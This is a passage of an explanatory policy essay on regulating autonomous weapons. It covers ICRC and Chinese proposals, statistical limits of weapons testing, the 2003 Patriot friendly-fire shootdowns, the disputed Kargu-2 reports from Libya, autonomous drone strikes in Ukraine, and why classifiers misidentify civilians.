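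The evidence on how these failures happen is much stronger than the evidence on how often they happen in weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of AI targeting, but it relies on the behaviour of AI models and provides no test data on weapons. The ICRC's technical report on human control (2019), which followed a 2018 meeting with independent experts, drew on experience with civilian autonomous systems. In its June 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC writes that AI "exponentially increases unpredictability", particularly if it is "non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. The paper offers no measurement to support "exponentially". The emphasis on non-deterministic AI also seems misplaced, because a program that always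 gives the same answer to the same image is just as hard to predict if nobody knows which image it will receive.

### What a clean test record proves

Armies can answer some of these worries by testing, since a run of trials without a failure puts an upper limit on the estimated failure rate. Suppose a weapon fails in each trial with some unknown probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so *np* is about 3 and the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

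After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. In 1,000 uses, it would fail ten times on average.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
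| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the trials alone cannot establish that. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials, and a single failure among the 300 raises it from 1% to about 1.6%. Trials of a weapon that destroys itself on impact are expensive. Simulation is cheaper, but the developers who build it may leave out the same things they missed when they collected the training images.

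The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose 290 of the 300 trials took place in open country and ten near a town. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% near towns. A weapon that failed there 20% of the time would still have an 11% chance of passing all ten, and the test report's summary would then list 300 trials with no failures.

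Testing every combination of conditions separately soon becomes impractical. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, day and night, and five enemy countermeasures make 120 combinations. Lowering the bound to 1% for each would take 36,000 trials, which would not cover any new countermeasure the enemy could develop afterward.

It is also a strong assumption that the test runs are independent. Three hundred runs against the same vehicle on the same range in the same week are closer to one trial repeated 300 times than to 300 independent trials. Failures in use will tend to cluster, because every copy of the weapon runs the same software and whatever causes one copy to fail will probably cause the others to fail. A weapon that averages ten failures in 1,000 uses could have none for a year and then dozens on the day the enemy finds a decoy that works. Testers also have to restart the count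 whenever the software changes, which could happen several times in one mission if the weapon learns in the field.

Testing can still give real confidence in a weapon that does one job in stable surroundings, such as shooting down missiles heading for a ship. The ICRC's proposed ban and its proposed limits on time and area depend on each other, because a given number of trials proves more when the surroundings can vary less.

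### China's "unacceptable" weapons

China has proposed a ban that also mentions machines behaving in ways people did not expect. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload;
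- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the weapon after it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, meaning that the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

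The proposed ban applies to weapons with "all of the five characteristics", and the paper suggests modelling it on the protocol on blinding lasers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a disarmament group's account of the talks, also describes the five characteristics as a set. It records that Canada asked whether the emphasis on lethality might allow non-lethal autonomous weapons.

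The ban would cover very little, because a weapon would need all five characteristics to fall under it. It would still allow a weapon that taught itself to attack new kinds of target, as long as it had an off switch, or one that nobody could recall, as long as it never learned. The fourth characteristic alone is nearly enough to make a weapon illegal already, since humanitarian law forbids weapons that kill regardless of their target. Probably no army would want a weapon with all five. The ICRC's 2021 wording, by contrast, would ban a weapon for insufficient predictability alone.

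In its paper, China sets stricter conditions for acceptable weapons, which must always be under human control, be reliable, comply with humanitarian law, and allow people to suspend them at any time. Many weapons therefore fall into neither category. A missile that cannot be recalled and does not learn is not unacceptable, but on a literal reading it is not acceptable either. China leaves the rules for acceptable weapons to each country, and warns that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence.

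The ability to stop a weapon still matters because it can help people limit the damage from unexpected effects. The ICRC covers this separately, with requirements for supervision and timely deactivation. An off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem before the strike and the enemy has not jammed the radio link.

According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China put forward the five characteristics in 2018 as its definition of all autonomous weapons, which would have left nearly every existing system outside the discussion. By 2022, China was using them to define only the class to be banned. It is unclear how firmly China still holds to them. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a CCW meeting that November, supports continuing the Geneva talks and mentions two of China's earlier position papers on military AI. It neither repeats nor withdraws the five characteristics,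 and it does not mention the 2022 paper. They are probably best treated as a position that China has not withdrawn but is not actively promoting.

### How much predictability is enough

The most common objection to the ICRC's proposed ban is that no weapon is fully predictable. Artillery shells scatter, bombs fail to explode, and missiles go off course. A proposal that the United States and five other countries submitted in 2022 reflects a similar view of what the law can demand. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 5* (2022), France drew attention to a paragraph under which people make some judgements in good faith, based on the information they have at the time, a standard that does not require certainty.

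The ICRC does not ask for certainty either, since its wording says "sufficiently" and its benchmark is a user who is "reasonably satisfied". The better reply to the comparison with artillery is that the two kinds of weapon err differently. Shells fall around the point a gunner chooses in a pattern established by tests, so the gunner can draw that pattern on a map and check what lies inside it. When an autonomous weapon mistakes a van for a launcher, it strikes wherever the van is, which could be anywhere in the area the weapon is searching. Holland Michel, in comments UNIDIR published with the 2021 report, said that all complex weapons fail, but autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

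Unpredictable failure is not unique to autonomous weapons, since any weapon with complicated software can fail in ways its makers did not imagine. Some simple autonomous weapons, such as a gun that fires at fast objects approaching a ship, can go wrong in fairly few ways. But the contrast with artillery holds for weapons that search large areas with learned target profiles. A commander's good faith does not help much if the missing information is about the weapon itself. The ban is addressed mainly to the person who decided beforehand how much the commander would know.

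A second complaint about the word "sufficiently" is that it has no number attached. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which introduced the 2020 study, acknowledged that it was not clear enough how to measure or enforce the right level of predictability. Supporters can answer that "excessive" has no number in the rule on proportionality either, and armies apply that rule every day. But the comparison is imperfect, because officers apply "excessive" to one attack at a time, with particular facts in front of them, while "sufficiently" would also determine whether a state may build a weapon at all. Developers have to commit money years ahead, so they have a fair claim to know how much predictability is required.

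A single maximum failure rate for all weapons would not work well. A rate of 1% might be tolerable for a weapon defending a ship far out at sea but indefensible for one searching for vehicles near a hospital. Negotiators would also have to say whether they meant 1% of missions, of strikes or of objects the weapon examines, which give very different results in the example of the two districts above. Requiring states to record the conditions of their trials, the number of trials and failures, and the resulting bound on the failure rate would be more practical. The chair's 2026 draft went a little way towards this by requiring tests in realistic and variable environments, a requirement the ICRC defended in August.

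The most serious objection is that a state could declare its own weapon predictable. Armies keep secret the test results and software that would serve as evidence, and outsiders could not refute the claim by looking at the weapon. Even after a bad strike, a government could call it a rare malfunction, since a failure rate of one in 1,000 does not rule out a failure on the first day. China's criteria have the same weakness, because only the developer knows how it expected the weapon to behave.

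Supporters of the ban usually reply that most of humanitarian law also depends on states judging themselves, and that the rules still guide military lawyers, engineers and manufacturers who want to comply. They are right, and an explicit ban would give a lawyer inside a defence ministry a stronger reason to refuse a weapon whose makers could not explain it. The ban would do less to restrain a rival state, because a government that honestly reported that its weapon was unpredictable would have to give it up, while one with lower standards could keep a similar weapon and say nothing. Outsiders can more easily check compliance with some of the ICRC's other proposals, since investigators can often establish what a weapon struck, and sometimes how long it had been in the air.

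## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and how a machine reads its surroundings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews had mistaken both aircraft for missiles. Armies seldom explain publicly how an automated weapon failed, but Britain and the United States released summaries of their inquiries, which describe in fair detail how the software and crews misidentified the aircraft.

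People supervised the Patriot in both cases, so the shootdowns are evidence about automation, not about a fielded autonomous weapon. The difference depends partly on the system's settings. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American policy group, lists the Patriot among systems that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

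### The Tornado

The Patriot's task in Iraq was to intercept ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. But a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Tornado that had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British board of inquiry's findings. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The object did not reply to the system's identification query, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired.

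The Patriot's software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered the identification query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The friendly Tornado met them as it started to descend, since it was moving like a missile and its faulty equipment did not answer the query. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

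The query is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which friendly equipment automatically answers a coded signal. The battery's encrypted query, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not answer it, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft over Iraq also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown.

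The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone. The board thought this isolation might have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. A better picture of the airspace would also have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

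Patriot crews were not allowed to engage an unidentified aircraft in a flight corridor, even if its IFF was not working, according to a battery commander quoted in FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. This rule might have saved the Tornado, but the software had labelled the aircraft a missile, so the crew applied the rules for missiles, which allowed them to shoot. They followed those rules correctly, and the American inquiry found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

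Waiting would probably have helped, since the British board believed that the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But to wait, the crew would have had to risk their lives on the assumption that a missile that appeared to be seconds away did not exist.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley reports that they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

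On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, its seeker switched on and detected an F/A-18.

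The official American summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. According to the summary, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and also took it for a missile. This agreement made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how the jet was mistaken for a missile, which would fly faster.

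It is unclear from the public record whether the director ordered a launch or triggered one by accident. Hawley's version explains more, but he was writing 14 years later and had long criticised the automatic mode. In his account, a safeguard failed because its operator misunderstood what the machine would do next. In the official account, people treated several reports as independent confirmation, though the batteries may have shared a source of error. Drones in a swarm could similarly reinforce one another's false label. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, warn that backup measures meant to make a system safer can undermine an operator's oversight.

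Crews already had reason to doubt their screens. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a journalist who was in a Patriot command post during the war and said that some of the missiles on the screens did not exist and others were American aircraft. Once, a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!"

### Why the crews trusted the system

The Army had taught Patriot crews automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, which people usually describe as a weakness of the individual operator. The British board found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". It is therefore impossible to tell from the incidents how much of the problem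 was psychological and how much was obedience to instructions.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Trusting the machine made sense there because almost anything on the radar would be a threat. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. When the Army introduced it in the 1980s, the official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because people were too slow to direct those engagements, and the apparent success made the Army complacent. Hawley warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992. A technical specialist on the later Army investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003.

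In 2003, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had produced a false missile on one sortie in 4,500, false missiles would have been as common as real ones. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could be expected to kill somebody. It still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. Both judgements are fair, because a system can be very good at stopping missiles and still endanger friendly aircraft.

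The Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful about this, because people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The general who commissioned his inquiry described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who monitor passively notice trouble late and then need time to understand it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. A formal requirement for "positive human control" had applied to such systems for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined it.

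The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists changes made after the shootdowns, including satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software that better identifies and classifies objects. Crews now learn to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

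People also make such mistakes when computers play little part. In a third incident in 2003, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. In March 2026, a piloted Kuwaiti jet was suspected of shooting down several American F-15s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A human check is useful mainly when the person has information that the machine lacks and enough time to use it. The Tornado's crew might have survived if someone in the battery could have seen the wider air picture.

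### What sensors measure

Sensors cannot detect hostility directly, so software must infer it from proxies such as heat, shape or radar emissions. The Patriot treated a steep approach and a missing reply to its identification signal as signs of hostility. Both were reasonable evidence, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder fails to reply, just as an enemy missile does.

In *Known Unknowns*, the UNIDIR study of battlefield data, Holland Michel argues that autonomous systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used in development. Such data are hard to get in war. Spazian and colleagues list the most common problems as incomplete data, poor-quality data, false data, and differences between development and deployment. The Patriot was not a modern learning system, but it had most of these problems. The battery near Ali Al Salem lacked identification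 codes and a wider air picture, interference created a false track near Karbala, and the software's general criteria were poorly suited to the local threat.

Newer sensors have the same difficulty with more complicated scenes. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 demonstration in which a company executive boasted that a targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for such an error if testers know about it. The article contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people. If testing had not revealed this error, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the result until after the shooting.

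An enemy can also cause these errors deliberately. Researchers stuck tape on a 35 mph road sign so that a Tesla in self-driving mode read it as 85 and accelerated. The same trick in war could make a civilian object look military, or hide a bomb from a robot sent to clear it.

The Patriot crews at least had a chance to question the label. When no person checks each strike, the weapon relies only on its sensors and on what its users assumed when they activated it. Those assumptions become less reliable with time, since a road that was empty at activation may have a school bus on it half an hour later.

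### Three vehicles an hour

An invented example shows how quickly such an assumption can become unreliable. A commander confirms that an area contains no civilians and then activates a weapon that searches it for military vehicles. Civilian vehicles enter at random, three an hour on average, and stay.

If we divide *t* hours into *n* very short intervals, the chance of an entry in any one interval is about 3*t*/*n*, so the chance of no entry in any of them is about (1 − 3*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e⁻³ᵗ, which is the chance that none has entered after *t* hours. Ten minutes is one sixth of an hour, so the chance is e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%.

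| Time since activation | Average number of entries | Chance that no civilian vehicle has entered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 61% |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 37% |
| 30 minutes | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 hour | 3 | 5% |
| 2 hours | 6 | 0.2% |

The commander's original check is still more likely than not to be accurate after ten minutes, but it is almost useless after an hour. This is the basic reason for limiting how long a weapon may operate without another check of the area.

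A time limit means little without a limit on area. If the weapon searches a larger area that civilian vehicles enter ten times as often, the chance that none enters within ten minutes falls below 1%. The commander would have to cut the time to one minute to bring the chance back to 61%. No single number of minutes would suit both a city and the open sea, so it makes more sense for a treaty to require such limits than to set specific values for them.

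Whether a vehicle that enters the area is in danger depends on what the weapon will attack. Suppose the target profile covers any lorry because the enemy uses ordinary lorries, and one civilian vehicle in three is a lorry. If one civilian lorry enters every hour on average, the chance that none enters in an hour is 37%. If the weapon instead attacks only military radars and would mistake one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a radar, the chance that no civilian vehicle it would attack enters in an hour is 99.7%. Restricting target types can therefore reduce the risk to civilians more than restricting how long the weapon operates.

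But the figure of one in 1,000 has to come from tests, and test conditions may not match those where the army uses the weapon, whereas anyone can check a time limit with a clock. A restriction on target types also depends on how the software labels an object. The batteries that fired at the F/A-18 were set to engage only ballistic missiles, but this did not protect the aircraft once the software had reported a ballistic missile. Holland Michel told Popular Science that even a weapon meant to attack only other machines could end up targeting people if its data about a building were incomplete.

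A cap on the number of strikes limits the harm from errors that nobody foresaw. Suppose a fault causes the weapon to treat every civilian vehicle as a target. Over ten hours, an average of 30 vehicles would enter the area, and the weapon might attack all of them if it had enough ammunition. With a cap of two strikes, it would stop after the second. This gives people a chance to examine the results before they authorise more strikes, though it does not make either of the first two more likely to be lawful.

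Real traffic is less orderly than this. Vehicles cluster in convoys and on market days, and the weapon's first strike changes the pattern because people flee and ambulances come. The table is probably too favourable once an attack has begun, which is another reason to pause after a strike.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, develops the case for such limits. It proposes controls on the weapon's parameters, such as target types, controls on the environment, and controls through human supervision. SIPRI says these controls are meant to reduce unpredictability or compensate for it. In the example, closing the road would control the environment by reducing traffic from three vehicles an hour to almost none. An operator who checked live video every ten minutes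 and could stop the weapon would return the risk to the top row of the table at each check.

The ICRC (2026) wants its proposed treaty to limit the time, area and scale of use, and to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. The Geneva drafts contain similar limits.

### Jamming and fast attacks

The military objection is that these limits would fail when armies most need autonomy. An enemy can jam the radio link so that the operator cannot watch the weapon or switch it off, and if the law demands constant supervision, the weapon can then no longer be used lawfully. Short time limits and small areas also make it harder to find a mobile missile launcher, which may stay hidden for hours.

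Fast attacks leave too little time for supervision even when the link works. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that defenders need a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of action, but luckily for the coalition, no more missiles came.

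The reply is strongest for limits that people set before launch. A timer needs no radio link, and designers can program the weapon to break off its attack if it loses contact. A boundary on the map is somewhat less secure, because false satellite signals might mislead the weapon about its position. Limits on missile defences can be narrow and still leave the machine free to react. For example, a ship's gun may fire automatically only at very fast objects close to the ship, during an attack and in waters without civilian traffic. The Patriot's crews faced nine missiles in a month, so they did not need to treat every hour as a missile attack, though somebody would have had to recognise the start of a real one in time.

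This does not fully answer the objection. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which presents the ICRC's view, says that systems may need to work at human speed, and missile defence often cannot. A requirement for constant supervision is also hard to meet when communications are jammed. Even limits set in advance would sometimes let the target escape a weapon that hunts launchers over a wide area behind enemy lines. Supporters of the limits have to argue that protecting civilians justifies these escapes, since there is no technical way to prevent them.

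How much armies would give up under limits on autonomous weapons depends on what they already do. In 2021, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* described its proposed restrictions as in line with current military practice. In 2022, Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* reported that weapons with autonomous functions were becoming able to operate for longer, over wider areas, in larger groups and against more types of target. If this continues, limits based on 2021 practice will rule out more of the weapons that armies have.

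## The drones reported in Libya and telling fighters from civilians

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described drones in Libya that may have attacked retreating fighters without a link to any operator. The Panel had not established that machines had attacked people autonomously for the first time, as several news outlets suggested. More than five years later, Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, reported that there was still no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people, though experts feared it could happen soon. People are the hardest targets for a machine to judge, because the law often protects one person and not another who looks the same.

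### What the Panel reported

In late March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government launched an offensive out of Tripoli against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey supported it with advanced weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. The Kargu-2 dives onto its target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

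The Panel's final report, S/2021/229, is 548 pages long, and the headlines came from a single paragraph. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for law students, reprints it. The Panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by piloted drones "or" by lethal autonomous weapon systems such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

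The Panel described how the weapons were programmed, but this does not establish that anyone used them that way in a particular attack. The phrase "remotely engaged" describes a strike by a human pilot at least as well as an autonomous one, and the word "or" leaves it unclear which kind of drone hit which target.

The Panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, which the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* noted in June 2021. In a generally careful article for The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, James Vincent wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but in the Panel's text the phrase seems to refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems those forces were using. Jack McDonald of King's College London noted that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it would be hard to attribute any death to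 one weapon.

The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the company's drones attacked autonomously and referred to "a manual operator pressing a button". İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* adds that the Panel relied on sources whose names it kept confidential.

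The denials are not conclusive either. Demir described the procedure of Turkey's own forces, but the Panel was writing about an offensive by Libyan forces. Güleryüz's statement counts against autonomous use only if he meant that an operator approves each strike, as he presumably did, because somebody also presses a button to activate an autonomous weapon. STM had advertised that the Kargu's on-board machine learning could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." In 2025 STM called a newer version "fully autonomous", but this version homes in on radio emissions, and the company had tested it against small drones. It is more like the Harpy, which homes in on radar, than a weapon that picks out soldiers.

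### Why outsiders can rarely tell

A Kargu-2 that selects its own target looks exactly like one under manual control, as the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge. Only the software differs, and the explosion may destroy the computer that ran it.

An operator's log or video would often show what happened, but the army that launched the drone owns both. If the drone had no radio link, there may be no such record. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge, makes this point in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) and expects violations to become easier to deny. The people who know what happened often have a reason to misrepresent it. A drone maker may want customers to believe its product is more autonomous than it is, and a government that has just killed civilians may prefer to insist that a person made the decision.

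This complicates a debate about acting before deployment. Blinding lasers would have left a recognisable injury, so doctors could have identified early victims. The first attack on a person by an autonomous weapon may or may not already have happened, and people outside the unit might not know. Supporters of a treaty therefore have no confirmed victim to point to, though opponents cannot treat that as evidence of restraint.

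UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* concluded that governments should settle their definitions. That would help, but even with a perfect definition, the Panel would not have known which mode the drones were in. Requiring the mode to be recorded, and the record to be kept somewhere other than on the drone, would address the problem more directly, though outsiders would still need access to the record.

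### Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia

Most military AI in Ukraine falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Some of it only recommends targets, and many drones use machine vision just to lock onto a target an operator has already chosen. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, locking on was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale in attacks by August 2026. Two reported cases go beyond locking on.

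A report emerged in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had tested ten autonomous drones against Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with on-board AI, and killed soldiers with no human decision after activation. Kyiv has not confirmed this. If it is accurate, it is the kind of event that the Panel never established had happened in Libya. Officially, Ukraine does not field such weapons, but in July 2026 its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

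There is better evidence of autonomous targeting in a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials and drone specialists who examined the wreckage believe an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left it to find its final target there. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that the drone's developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

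Investigators had more evidence than in Libya. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting radio signals. Some failed to explode. Each carried a small Nvidia computer, and the one from the fatal drone was unencrypted, so specialists could examine its stored images of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of object the drone was to attack. An army could remove much of this evidence by encrypting the computer and leaving an unused antenna in place.

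Nearly all of the evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the hardware was its own, but the published photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Still, the physical evidence is consistent with that side's account. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

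The drone was searching for an object, so these deaths do not contradict the experts who knew of no confirmed attack directly on people. The immediate cause seems to have been a navigation failure, and the drone did not misidentify a civilian as a soldier. However, the plan was to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station, which could easily have killed people too. Of the ICRC's proposals, the restriction to objects that are military by nature would most clearly forbid this attack, while a ban on targeting people would not cover it.

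The parts are also easy to get. The computer costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but it arrives there through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Ukrainian intelligence has found the same model in a Russian cruise missile, though the missile is not necessarily autonomous, since such a computer can also help a weapon navigate.

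### Whom soldiers may attack

An attacker has to know more about a person than what they look like. Soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants, even retreating ones, so Haftar's troops did not become protected by running away. But soldiers may not attack a combatant who is *hors de combat* through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. Army medics are also protected, even though they wear uniforms.

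Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who plants a mine in the road is a lawful target while doing it, but one who sells food to soldiers is not. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, whether an act counts as direct participation depends on whether it is likely to cause enough military harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether it is meant to help one side against the other. A camera cannot measure any of these. If it records a man digging at the roadside, he could be burying a mine or repairing a drain.

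Clothing and weapons do not reliably show who is a fighter. In many wars, fighters do not wear uniforms, and civilians carry rifles to guard their homes or animals. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, excerpted by Rešlová, the UN expert Christof Heyns gives the example of telling a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. Kallenborn contrasts identifying people with identifying radars. A child walking down the street will not have a powerful radar in a backpack, but image-recognition software might classify the child as a soldier.

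Surrender is especially difficult to recognise because it depends on what a person intends. Raised hands or a white cloth are clear enough to another soldier nearby. A man who drops his rifle and walks towards the enemy may also be surrendering, but to a sensor he looks much like an attacker. A wounded soldier lying still can look the same on a thermal camera as a healthy one lying in wait. People can only surrender to a weapon if they know it is there and might respond, and it is unclear how anybody would surrender to a small drone arriving at high speed.

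*Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch's first major report on autonomous weapons, argues that soldiers recognise people's intentions partly by understanding their emotions. It gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but an autonomous weapon might register only two armed people and a third running towards it.

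The example is effective, but it is a prediction about technology, and software has since become far better at describing pictures, so a current model might well label the scene correctly. It is harder to say how often it would do so through smoke, from a bad angle and on a cheap computer, when enemy fighters have learned to look harmless.

### The same classifier in two places

Suppose a classifier correctly flags 95% of combatants and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. In a district of 10,000 people, 100 of them combatants, it would flag 95 combatants and 99 of the 9,900 civilians. More than half of the people it flagged would be civilians.

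In an area with 1,000 combatants among 10,000 people, the same classifier flags 950 combatants and 90 civilians, so civilians are about 9% of those flagged. The table shows how this share changes with the number of combatants.

| Combatants among 10,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
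| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

If a weapon flags 95% of combatants and 1% of civilians, and a fraction *p* of the people it observes are combatants, the chance that a flagged person is a combatant is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). A manufacturer can measure the two rates at least roughly before a war, but nobody can measure *p* that early because it depends on where and when the army uses the weapon.

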